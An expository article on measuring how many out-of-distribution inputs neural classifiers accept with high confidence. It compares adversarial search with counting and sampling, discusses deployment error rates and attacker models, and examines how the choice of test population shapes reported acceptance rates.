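# Counting the out-of-distribution inputs that a classifier accepts with high confidence

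## High-confidence acceptance of out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labeled examples. A network trained to read handwritten digits will assign any image of the right size to one of ten digit classes, even if the image shows a letter of the alphabet, a shrunken photograph of a frog or television static. Such images are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning that they do not come from the distribution that supplied the training data. Networks often assign OOD inputs to a class with near-certainty. Researchers have known this since the mid-2010s, largely from examples they searched for. Those examples do not show how many such inputs there are or how often a system would encounter one. Answering these questions requires counting inputs that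 nobody has collected, or estimating their number.

### From logits to confidence

For every class the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. A function named softmax then turns the K logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The network predicts the class with the largest p_k, and that value is its confidence. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so a binary classifier usually has a single logit z, and its confidence in the positive class is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives 99.3%.

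The exponential in softmax is part of the reason classifiers accept out-of-distribution inputs with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, so softmax rarely spreads its probability evenly over the classes. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%.

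The other part is that the probabilities must sum to 1, so the K classes share all the probability and none is left for "none of these". Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which could have supported such an answer. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do logits of −10 and −15. An input with low logits for every class can therefore get the same confidence as one with a high logit for its own class.

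Unlike ordinary classifiers, some are designed to be able to reject an input. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) proposed OpenMax, which no longer requires the probabilities of the known classes to sum to 1 and rejects inputs far from those classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves, for a common type of network, that this class dominates far from the training data.

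A system that acts on a classifier's output accepts an input as a member of a class when the score z for that class reaches a threshold λ, so that z ≥ λ. A confidence threshold p converts into a logit threshold by λ = ln(p / (1 − p)), so 99% corresponds to 4.6 and 99.99% to 9.2. (With more than two classes, the formula gives the log-odds of the chosen class against all the others together.) Logits are easier to read at the top of the range, where probabilities are all close to 1. For example, *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top-class probability above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. For language models, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability, so the condition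 for acceptance is z ≤ λ.

### Three kinds of input that get confused

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) defines OOD inputs as all candidate inputs that are not in-distribution, which is a very mixed set.

Some of the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a classifier accepts with high confidence are natural images of classes not on its list. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had a mean confidence of 92% on typeface characters and 86% on handwritten characters from other scripts. According to *CORE* (2026), natural images that resemble the known classes in meaning can produce confident logits, and any OOD detector that uses only the logits will then miss them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more generally that such a detector tests whether the prediction is unconfident, not whether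 the input is OOD.

An input is unrecognizable if a person sees no meaningful object or sentence in it. Examples include static, abstract patterns and strings of random words. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) stresses that unrecognizable inputs vastly outnumber all others if every possible arrangement of pixels counts as an input.

A count of accepted inputs that show none of the classes leaves out ordinary adversarial examples, which are class members that someone has altered slightly. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) cites an image of a lion that a network labels a library after a change humans can't see. The picture still shows a lion, so the network has confused one class with another. Some researchers also call these inputs OOD, on the grounds that the alteration moves the image off the distribution of natural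 data.

Results for one kind of out-of-distribution input may not carry over to another. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly across classes on noise images and on the nearby images where it was most confident. Mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the minimum for ten classes. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with different classes, it stayed at 76.4%.

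### Unrecognizable images with near-certain labels

The best-known demonstration is by Nguyen and colleagues, who used two trained networks: LeNet, which reads MNIST digits, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks one of these images at random, mutates it, and runs the network on the result. The mutated image replaces the stored image for every class in which it scores higher.

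The evolutionary search encoded images in two ways. The direct encoding stores a separate number for each pixel, starts from uniform random noise, and mutates pixels independently. The indirect encoding uses a small network that computes a pixel's color from its position, which favors symmetry and repetition. On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, which was harder, the indirect encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% over the 1,000 classes after 5,000 generations, and many individual images passed 99.99%. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it passed 99% for 45 classes. A separate method, gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the network's output with respect to the pixels, also produced mostly unrecognizable images at 99.99%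 confidence.

Retraining with these images labeled as a separate class lowered the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7% on ImageNet. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference.

These results show that such images exist, which was the paper's aim, but not how common they are. Nguyen and colleagues favor the explanation that a classifier may assign each class a region of input space far larger than the part its training examples occupy. Their experiments could not measure the size of that region, because they used adversarial search, which optimizes for one input on which the classifier fails. It moves directly toward extreme inputs and does not count the ones it skips.

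A search that reaches only low confidence doesn't show that high-confidence inputs are rare, either. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the original experiments. With AlexNet and the direct encoding, it obtained a median confidence of 25.9% at 8,000 queries per class, close to the original figure. With 50,000 queries per class, the median rose to 99.9%, so the original figure was evidently low because the search was too short. The paper also introduces a simpler method, which starts from a black image, changes one color value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises confidence in the target class. On ViT-B/16, a more recent transformer network, this method gave a median confidence of 99.6% with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed.

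Gupta and colleagues infer from the ease of the search that fooling images are abundant in pixel noise. I would not follow them there, if "I" had a vote in arithmetic: 

a search can be easy even when its target is vanishingly rare. Take a lock with 784 dials of 256 positions each, which opens at a single combination. If the lock displays how many dials are right, a patient person opens it within about 200,000 tries, turning one dial at a time. It still has only one working combination out of 256^784. A classifier that reports its confidence gives a search the same kind of help.

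Sampling and searching gave different results in an experiment by Hein and colleagues. Their ordinary MNIST network had a mean confidence of 46.3% on smoothed noise images. When they searched the neighborhood of each image for the most confident point, the mean rose to 100%.

They also proved that multiplying almost any input by a growing factor makes the confidence of a ReLU network tend to 1. ReLU units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually stays in one region. The logits then change at different constant rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest grows without limit. The result requires that no two classes share the same linear function in a region. It does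 not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum value, and it does not give the share of image space that a network accepts.

### Counts, rates and the size of the input space

Let X be the input space, the set of all inputs of the allowed format, let O be the OOD inputs in it, and let z(x) be the score of input x for the class in question. Two quantities then describe the problem:

- The count of accepted OOD inputs, N(λ), is the number of x in O with z(x) ≥ λ.
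- The acceptance rate, R(λ), is the probability that z(x) ≥ λ for an OOD input x drawn from a reference distribution, a probability distribution over inputs that the investigator has to choose.

If the reference distribution gives every input the same weight, the rate R(λ) is the count N(λ) divided by the number of inputs in O, so either can be calculated from the other. Otherwise, a large count can occur with a low rate. For example, most possible images are static, but a working camera almost never produces it, so a classifier that accepts static with high confidence can have an enormous count and a tiny rate in use.

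Many OOD studies report mean confidence, but networks with the same mean can accept very different shares of the inputs at a given threshold. If a network gives every noise image exactly 91% confidence, its mean is 91% and no image passes a threshold of 99%. A network that gives 82% of the images full confidence and the rest 50% also has a mean of 91%, but 82% of the images pass.

A 28 by 28 grayscale image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888 (e^4347). A computer that had classified a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly 4 × 10^26 of them. Complete enumeration is feasible only for very small inputs, such as the roughly 34 million black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels on which Liu and colleagues checked their sampling method. The number of possible texts also grows exponentially with length.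 With the 50,257-token vocabulary of the language model GPT-2, there are more than 10^117 sequences of 25 tokens.

Researchers give these counts as logarithms because even a tiny share of the input space can exceed 10^308, roughly the limit of standard floating-point numbers. Suppose a digit classifier accepted one OOD image in every 10^100, with all images equally likely. Random sampling would practically never find one, yet about 10^1788 of them would exist. The natural logarithm of that count is about 4117, compared with 4347 for all possible images.

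Any count needs a defined population that specifies which inputs are eligible and how much weight each one has. It also needs an estimator that can handle rare outputs, because random samples from a large input space seldom include inputs on which the classifier is confident. One approach estimates the whole output distribution, which is how many inputs receive each output value.

The count also requires a judgment of which accepted inputs are OOD, and the classifier can't make that judgment because it is what is being tested. Listing the genuine class members isn't possible because there are too many. If each pixel in one clear 784-pixel image of a 7 can either keep its value or shift by a single gray level, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, images that a person would read as the same 7. The border between class members and OOD inputs is also blurry. Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues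 evolved resemble their target class once a viewer knows the label. Their "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and whether it belongs in the count depends on what the person labeling it has been told to look for.

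## When a count tells you more than an example

Adversarial search can find an input on which a classifier fails. The number of accepted OOD inputs, N(λ), or the acceptance rate, R(λ), measures how much it fails, but usually takes more computing and labeling to obtain. Whether to search or count depends on the decision the result will inform.

### What a search can establish

A successful search shows that a failure exists, because anyone can feed the same input to the classifier and see the result. The search also takes little compute. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a simple, fast method that exploits the nearly linear behavior of networks. Training an MNIST network on the inputs this method produced lowered its test error.

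The inputs that a search finds can also give clues about why a classifier fails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They then altered test images until the first network misclassified all of them. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these images. When they enlarged the alterations by more than half, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The weakness was therefore not just an accident of one training set, and counting each network's failures would not have revealed that.

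A search that finds no failures doesn't show how many exist. It may have stopped too early, as the original AlexNet search did, or lacked a usable gradient. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, examined several published defenses that make gradients vanish, which stalls standard searches but leaves the errors in place. When they added Gaussian noise to images, the defenses did not reduce the networks' error rate. Measuring that rate would have revealed the problem even though the searches missed it.

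Successful searches don't give the count either. Finding one out-of-distribution input that the classifier accepts with high confidence shows only that N(λ) is at least 1. Finding a million different ones would raise that lower bound to a million, but the true count could still be 10^1000. These finds also don't show the rate at which the classifier accepts such inputs, because the search picked them for their high scores.

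Random sampling also misses rare failures. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 172 safety properties that it violates for at least one input. For 8 of these properties, ten billion random inputs included no violations, which would wrongly suggest that none existed. An estimator designed for rare events found violations of all 172.

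### Ranking models and tracking training

Suppose two networks both accept some images of static. Finding one such image for each gives no reason to prefer either network. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about verifiers, programs that prove whether any input in a given region breaks a stated property. A verifier returns the same answer for a network that fails on one input in the region as for one that fails on nearly all of them. The two networks differ in their violation rate, the share of inputs in the region that break the property.

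The argument is sound, but the ranking holds only for the inputs used to compute the rate. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained several networks to recognize the digit 1 and tested how well their scores separated 1s from other images. On a scale where 100 is perfect, a convolutional network reached 93.9 and a plain multilayer network 92.0 when the other images were Japanese characters. When the other images came from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, the convolutional network reached only 79.4, while the multilayer network reached 90.7.

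Liu and colleagues propose weighting every possible input equally, which fixes the population and so produces a single ranking. But that ranking would depend almost entirely on how the networks treat static, and a buyer whose cameras photograph handwriting might prefer the lower-ranked network. If one network has the lower rate of high-confidence acceptance on every population that matters to the buyer, the choice is easy. Otherwise, someone has to decide which population matters most.

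Rates can also show whether training is working. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network for 100 more passes through the data, using a method that guards against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At intervals, they took 50 test images and estimated what share of each image's altered copies changed the network's prediction. The typical share fell as training went on for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes. A yes-or-no check for copies that changed the prediction would have given the same answer at every stage for any image that always had at least one.

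Marzari and colleagues suggest minimizing the number of violations during training. This risks improving the network only on the inputs that the count covers. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained to have low confidence on noise still had high confidence on photographs of unfamiliar classes.

### From a rate to expected harm

Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never fails, so the manufacturer has to decide whether failures are rare enough. For that, the manufacturer needs a failure rate and has to combine it with information about the inputs the system will receive.

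Take a system that processes 10 million inputs a day. Suppose that 2% of them are OOD and that the classifier accepts 0.1% of those. The expected number of wrong acceptances is

10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 200 a day.

The acceptance rate comes from testing the classifier, but the 2% describes the world in which it will run, and before deployment that figure is often a guess. The result is proportional to it:

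| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs a day | Wrong acceptances a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 2% | 200,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |

If the operator doesn't know whether 0.1% or 10% of inputs are out-of-distribution, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of 100. Refining the acceptance rate from 0.1% to 0.12% would then do little to improve it, and a day of looking through logged inputs would help more.

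The number of wrong acceptances depends on the mix of OOD inputs as well as their total share. Suppose 1.9% of all inputs are blank or corrupted images, of which the classifier accepts 0.01%, and another 0.1% are clear pictures of unfamiliar objects, of which it accepts 1.8%. The first group causes 19 wrong acceptances a day and the second causes 180, again about 200 in total. If the number of unfamiliar objects doubles, the OOD share rises only from 2% to 2.1%, but wrong acceptances nearly double, to 379. An acceptance rate measured on one mix of inputs can therefore be misleading for another.

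The calculation gives an average, and the actual number will stay near it only if inputs arrive independently. In that case, most days would have between about 170 and 230 wrong acceptances. But a camera that freezes on a wrongly accepted frame and sends it once a second adds 86,400 in a day. To estimate harm from any of these counts, the operator also needs to know how much harm a wrong acceptance does, which may be trivial for a photo album and severe for a car.

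### Good and bad inputs with the same score

Liu and colleagues also argue for counting because it bears on what a score means. Suppose a classifier gives a logit of 10 to some genuine images of a 1 and to vastly more images that show nothing. Someone who sees only the logit can't tell which kind of image produced it and has to inspect the image, which defeats the purpose of the classifier. They concluded that one of their networks had this defect, because nearly all the high-scoring images they sampled were unstructured. They accept that some genuine digits get the same scores, and argue that the mixture is itself the fault. An example of each kind would not establish this, because the argument depends on their relative numbers.

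How much this matters depends on where the inputs come from. In the deployment example, suppose that a tenth of the 9.8 million ordinary inputs belong to the class in question and that the classifier accepts them all. It then accepts 980,000 inputs correctly and 200 wrongly. Ignoring confusion between the known classes, 99.98% of the accepted inputs belong to the class. This can be true even if nearly all the possible images that the classifier would accept are static.

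The mixed-output argument therefore shows that a high score alone is poor evidence when the source of the input is unknown or when something other than a camera produced it. For example, a program may have generated the image by maximizing the score. Liu and colleagues mention another case, a noise-like pattern that an attacker designs to disrupt a car's recognition of stop signs or traffic lights. The argument does not show that a classifier is useless on its normal inputs.

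### An attacker needs only one failure

The main objection to counting is that attackers can search for one failure and repeat it, rather than drawing inputs at random. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, shows that a low error rate does little to stop this. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the classifier makes a mistake, then keeps resubmitting that image. With an error rate of ε, the first mistake takes 1/ε tries on average, or 50 tries if the error rate is 2%. An attacker who finds a mistake on the 50th try and submits 10,000 images in total will cause errors on 99.51% of them.

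The classifier would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 to keep that figure at 5%. Even then, the share of errors approaches 100% as the number of submissions grows. In the deployment example, an attacker drawing from the same OOD inputs would need about 1,000 tries to find one the classifier accepts. If the error rate were ten times lower, the attacker would need about 10,000 tries, which is still only a thousandth of the daily traffic.

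Goodfellow concludes that a fixed classifier can't be secure against this attack unless its error rate is zero, and he recommends research on models that keep changing after deployment. He says that *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, recommends reducing the error rate and the total volume of inputs that cause errors. He now considers that insufficient. Webb and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their own method, writing that the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are when the adversary is effective.

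One reply is that a failed attempt can have serious consequences for the attacker. Goodfellow's example is a guarded building with face recognition at the entrance, where an intruder wears patterned glasses designed to fool the system. If the guard arrests the intruder after one in ten failed attempts, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the intruder has a 17% chance of getting in before being arrested. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1%, so a low success rate is a real deterrent here.

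A low success rate deters an intruder much less if they can buy the same system and practice at home, or build a similar one and rely on what fools it also fooling the original. Goodfellow notes that the rate is still somewhat useful, because it indicates what share of people could get in with the right glasses and so how hard it would be to recruit one. A detector of faked images on a public website is at the other extreme, since anyone can upload hundreds of candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones pass.

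Another reply is that not every accepted input is useful to an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who can submit anything from those whose input must look normal to a person or must carry some particular content. An image of static may open an unattended gate, but a guard watching the screen would stop it. They also cite sounds that people can't understand but that voice-controlled devices interpret as commands. These are close to an audio equivalent of an accepted unrecognizable image. But the attack is no longer secret if a person is in the room and the device confirms each command aloud.

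Finally, many failures happen without an attacker. The 200 wrong acceptances a day would occur even if nobody attacked the system, and an operator has to plan for them.

These replies justify counting for accidents and for attacks in which each attempt uses up resources, but they don't make the count a general measure of security. If the rate of accepted inputs is ε, an attacker who samples blindly needs 1/ε tries on average. A guided search can be far faster, so the rate gives an upper bound on the effort required but no lower bound.

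### Rare failures close to ordinary inputs

Szegedy and colleagues found failures that were very close to ordinary images but hard to find by random sampling. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network choose a given wrong class, while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, typical changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0% on several networks. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors on two of those networks. Even digits with noise of standard deviation 1, which a person can hardly read, were classified correctly 51% of the time.

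"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. It suggested that the pockets might be like the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line even though there is one arbitrarily close to every point. Szegedy et al. did not know how often adversarial examples occur and left the question to future research.

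*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) accepts that a classifier with this property is possible, since one could write a rule that gives the wrong answer for every rational number and the right answer for all others. But it asks why training would produce such a strange rule. The comparison with rational numbers is also loose for digital images, whose pixels can take only a finite number of values.

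Ford and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which rare and nearby failures go together without any pockets. Take a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let p be the share of the noisy copies that the network gets wrong, assuming that the noise does not change the correct label. Now suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the original image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. The error rate is therefore p = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

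d = −σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With p = 1% and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy is about σ√n from the original, where n is the number of pixel values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, which gives a distance of about 39. The nearest error is thus more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Even so, 99% of the noisy copies cause no error, because random noise spreads over all directions and very little of its length lies in the direction of the nearest error.

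The formula also implies that the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. With the same noise, reducing the rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much heavier noise, σ = 0.6, the rate would have to be below 10^−15 for the distance to exceed 5. No practical number of random samples could confirm a rate that low.

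To test the formula, they took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found, for each test image, the noise level that produced a 1% error rate. They then used a gradient-based method to search for the nearest error. For most images, its distance was close to the prediction. The search can miss closer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

### Where the boundary is not flat

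One MNIST network was a clear exception to this pattern. Its designers had trained it to resist small changes, and it appears to have learned to threshold its input, pushing each pixel toward black or white, which erases them. But in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. A search for small changes that cause errors would therefore rank it above the ordinary network, even though it makes more errors in noise.

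An error rate for one wrong class can also be a poor way to estimate how close errors in other classes are. Ford and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network called 0.1% of the copies a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that class found one at 0.189. But a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, which the network called an indri, a kind of lemur.

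The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a related theorem, applies to any set of errors, even one without a flat boundary. It guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error, but it does not limit how far the original image is from one. For example, if a classifier failed only on the 1% of noisy copies farthest from the original, most noisy copies would be within about 0.2 of an error, while the original would be about 39 from the nearest one.

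The same geometry applies to OOD inputs if we count acceptances instead of errors. We can start from an image of static that the classifier rejects, add noise, and measure how often it accepts the result. If the boundary of the accepted region is flat nearby, the formula converts that rate into the distance from the original image to the nearest accepted one. Otherwise, we have to estimate the rate by sampling and find the distance by a separate search.

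### Choosing between search, count and both

A search that stops at the first failure is the right choice when a single failure would settle the decision, as it would for an operator who won't install a lock that any image of static can open. If the search finds nothing, a failure may still exist, and only a proof that covers every allowed input can rule it out.

A count is more useful than an example for questions that depend on an amount, such as which of two flawed models to buy, whether training is still helping, or how many wrong acceptances to expect in a day. The count has to be over a population of inputs that the decision-makers accept as relevant. If they can't agree on one, a search for examples is more useful than a rate that nobody can interpret.

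A system that handles ordinary traffic and also takes inputs from strangers needs both a rate estimate and a search for failures. The rate gives the expected number of accidents, and the search gives an idea of how quickly a determined person could find an input that the classifier wrongly accepts with high confidence. It makes sense to search first, because the search takes little effort and may already rule the system out. The inputs it finds must stay out of the sample used to estimate the rate, because the search selects for failures.

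## Choosing the inputs to count over

An acceptance rate depends on the inputs as much as on the classifier. Hein and colleagues set one threshold for their ordinary MNIST network, at the level where it accepted 95% of the real test digits. They then applied that threshold to other images:

| Images | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in grayscale | 0.3% |
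| Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing | 12.1% |
| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 37.4% |
| Smoothed noise, altered to maximize confidence | 100.0% |

Every row uses the same network and threshold. An acceptance rate quoted for this network could be almost any figure and still be accurate if the images aren't named.

### The standard benchmark figure

Each share in this table is a false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), which is the percentage of OOD inputs that the classifier accepts when it accepts 95% of real class members.

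Suppose a test uses 100 digits and 50 letters, and the 95th-highest confidence among the digits is 0.80. A threshold of 0.80 then accepts 95 digits. If 12 of the letters also reach 0.80, the FPR95 is 12/50, or 24%. This is R(λ) for a reference distribution that weights each letter equally, where the digits determine λ.

Because the in-distribution images determine the threshold, a high FPR95 doesn't necessarily mean that the network accepts out-of-distribution inputs with high confidence. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compares two ImageNet networks whose threshold was a confidence of only 38%. Anyone who wants to count high-confidence acceptances should therefore fix the threshold λ in advance, for instance at 99%, and report the share of the test set that reaches it.

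The choice of in-distribution images can change which method looks better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared plain softmax confidence with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. The FPR95 of softmax confidence was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when the in-distribution set was all ImageNet validation images, but 16.55% better when it was only the images that the network classified correctly. A likely reason is that misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so accepting 95% of all images requires a lower threshold, which also lets in more OOD inputs.

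Some authors reverse the roles and treat OOD inputs as the positives. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the figure as the share of in-distribution images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching 95% of the letters might require a threshold of 0.97. If 30 digits fall below that, the reversed figure is 30% rather than 24%.

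Papers also often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random class member scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. The AUROC needs no threshold, but it depends just as much on the test set.

### Five populations

| Population | What it represents | What it misses | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible input, with equal weight | The whole input space | How often each input occurs | Liu and colleagues |
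| A collected OOD dataset | The kinds of input its collectors chose | Kinds they did not think of | Hendrycks and Gimpel, Hein and colleagues, most benchmarks |
| Samples from a generative model | What the generator tends to produce | What it rarely or never produces | Researchers who test classifiers without a test set |
| Altered copies of real inputs | Sensor noise and small changes | Inputs unlike the originals | Webb and colleagues, Ford and colleagues |
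| Logged traffic | What the system has received so far | New kinds of input and future attacks | Operators of deployed systems |

### Giving every input equal weight

Liu and colleagues argue that without prior knowledge about the inputs, all possible inputs should count equally. They base this on the principle of equal a priori probabilities from statistical physics, which assigns the same probability to every microscopic state that an isolated system in equilibrium can occupy. They also say that testing a model on inputs that a sampler draws from the model itself avoids the biases of people who assemble test sets.

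Some arithmetic shows what this choice implies. Take one clear 28 by 28 image of a 7 and let each pixel shift by up to 10 of its 256 gray levels. A black pixel can then take 11 values and a mid-gray one 21, so there are at least 11^784 variants, or about e^1880, and a person would still read them as a 7. But 11^784 images are only

(11/256)^784 ≈ e^−2467

of the input space. Repeating this with a trillion different digits would add less than 28 to the exponent.

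Nearly all the other images are static. If every image is equally likely, each pixel is an independent draw from 0 to 255. The average of an image's 784 pixels then has a standard deviation of 2.6 around the midpoint of 127.5, so more than 99.9% of all images have an average between 117 and 138. A white digit on a black background is much darker than that. Equal weighting therefore amounts to a near-certain prediction that the next image will be medium-gray static, even though it may sound like an admission of ignorance. No user of a digit reader sends such images.

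Physicists accept the principle because its predictions agree with experiments. I know of no such evidence for images, and I wouldn't expect any, because cameras photograph objects and neighboring pixels usually show the same object.

The effect of weighting all inputs equally also depends on the file format. Suppose one format stores the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and another stores its square root. If all stored values are equally likely, a quarter of the pixels have a brightness below 0.25 in the first format and half of them do in the second. The two formats can hold the same pictures, but counting with equal weights gives a different acceptance rate in each.

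For text, the maximum length matters most. With GPT-2's vocabulary, texts of the maximum length outnumber all shorter texts combined by about 50,000 to 1, so a count that weights every text equally is almost entirely a count of the longest ones. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with a classifier of movie-review sentiment. The longest texts in its dataset had 66 tokens but a typical one had 10, so they tested the two lengths separately.

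An equal-weight count can also give a very low grade to a classifier that works well in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 88% of test photographs correctly. They put its precision (the share of accepted inputs that belong to the class) at 0 over the whole input space, because uninformative images filled the range of scores that photographs receive.

The equal-weight count directly measures how much of the input space a classifier assigns to a class. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of fooling images depends on that quantity. The count does not, however, predict the classifier's errors in use.

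### Why the ReLU theorem does not settle the count

The theorem by Hein and colleagues, that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence toward 1, seems to offer the accepted share of the input space without any sampling. The network's linear regions are convex, so a ray from the origin never returns to one it has left and ends up in a single region. There, the logit of class k at the point αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. If class m has the largest v_k·x, its confidence is

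1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} e^(α(v_k − v_m)·x + a_k − a_m)).

Each (v_k − v_m)·x is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows.

As a ball around the origin grows, the fraction of its volume where the network is at least 99% confident approaches 100%. The same is true for any other confidence threshold below 100%, so almost all of an unbounded input space would count as accepted.

However, pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image scaled up along a ray from the origin leaves this range once its brightest pixel passes 1. In a random image of 784 pixels, the brightest pixel is typically around 0.999, so the image can grow by only about 0.1%, while the theorem is about much larger scalings.

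For each of 10,000 images of uniform noise, Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest factor α by which they could multiply the image to get 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for a network trained on photographs of house numbers. They then projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range by setting every value above 1 to 1. Confidence stayed above 95% for 98.7% of the images on MNIST and 99.9% on CIFAR-10.

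So ordinary networks accept some strange images inside the box, but these figures come from an unusual set of inputs. Multiplying a uniform noise image by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values above 1, so the projected image is nearly white.

For MNIST, extra training against confident noise raised the median factor in the same experiment to 3 × 10^15, and none of the projected images reached 95% confidence. The network without this training accepted nearly all of its projected images. The theorem covers both networks equally, so it does not determine how many such images a network accepts. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* adds an extra class as a remedy, but its guarantee applies far from the data and does not bound the share of ordinary-sized images that a network accepts.

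### Collected test sets

Most published rates come from datasets collected for another purpose and later treated as OOD. Zhang and colleagues tried to standardize this practice with a benchmark that covers nearly 40 detection methods and sorts the test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains pictures of other objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. No method performed best on every dataset.

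Zhang and colleagues found it hard to judge nearness by meaning across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Results are therefore worse on near-OOD images partly because of how the groups were defined. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the makers of ImageNet-O, another common test set, chose images on which a ResNet-50 network had high confidence. An acceptance rate measured on ImageNet-O therefore has the same defect as one measured on the results of an adversarial search.

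A test set also needs a rule for familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution, because "dog" is still the right answer. Zhu and colleagues would have the system reject the photograph if the network misclassifies it. Under their rule, which inputs should be rejected depends on the network. This suits a safety check but makes it awkward to compare networks on the same set of inputs.

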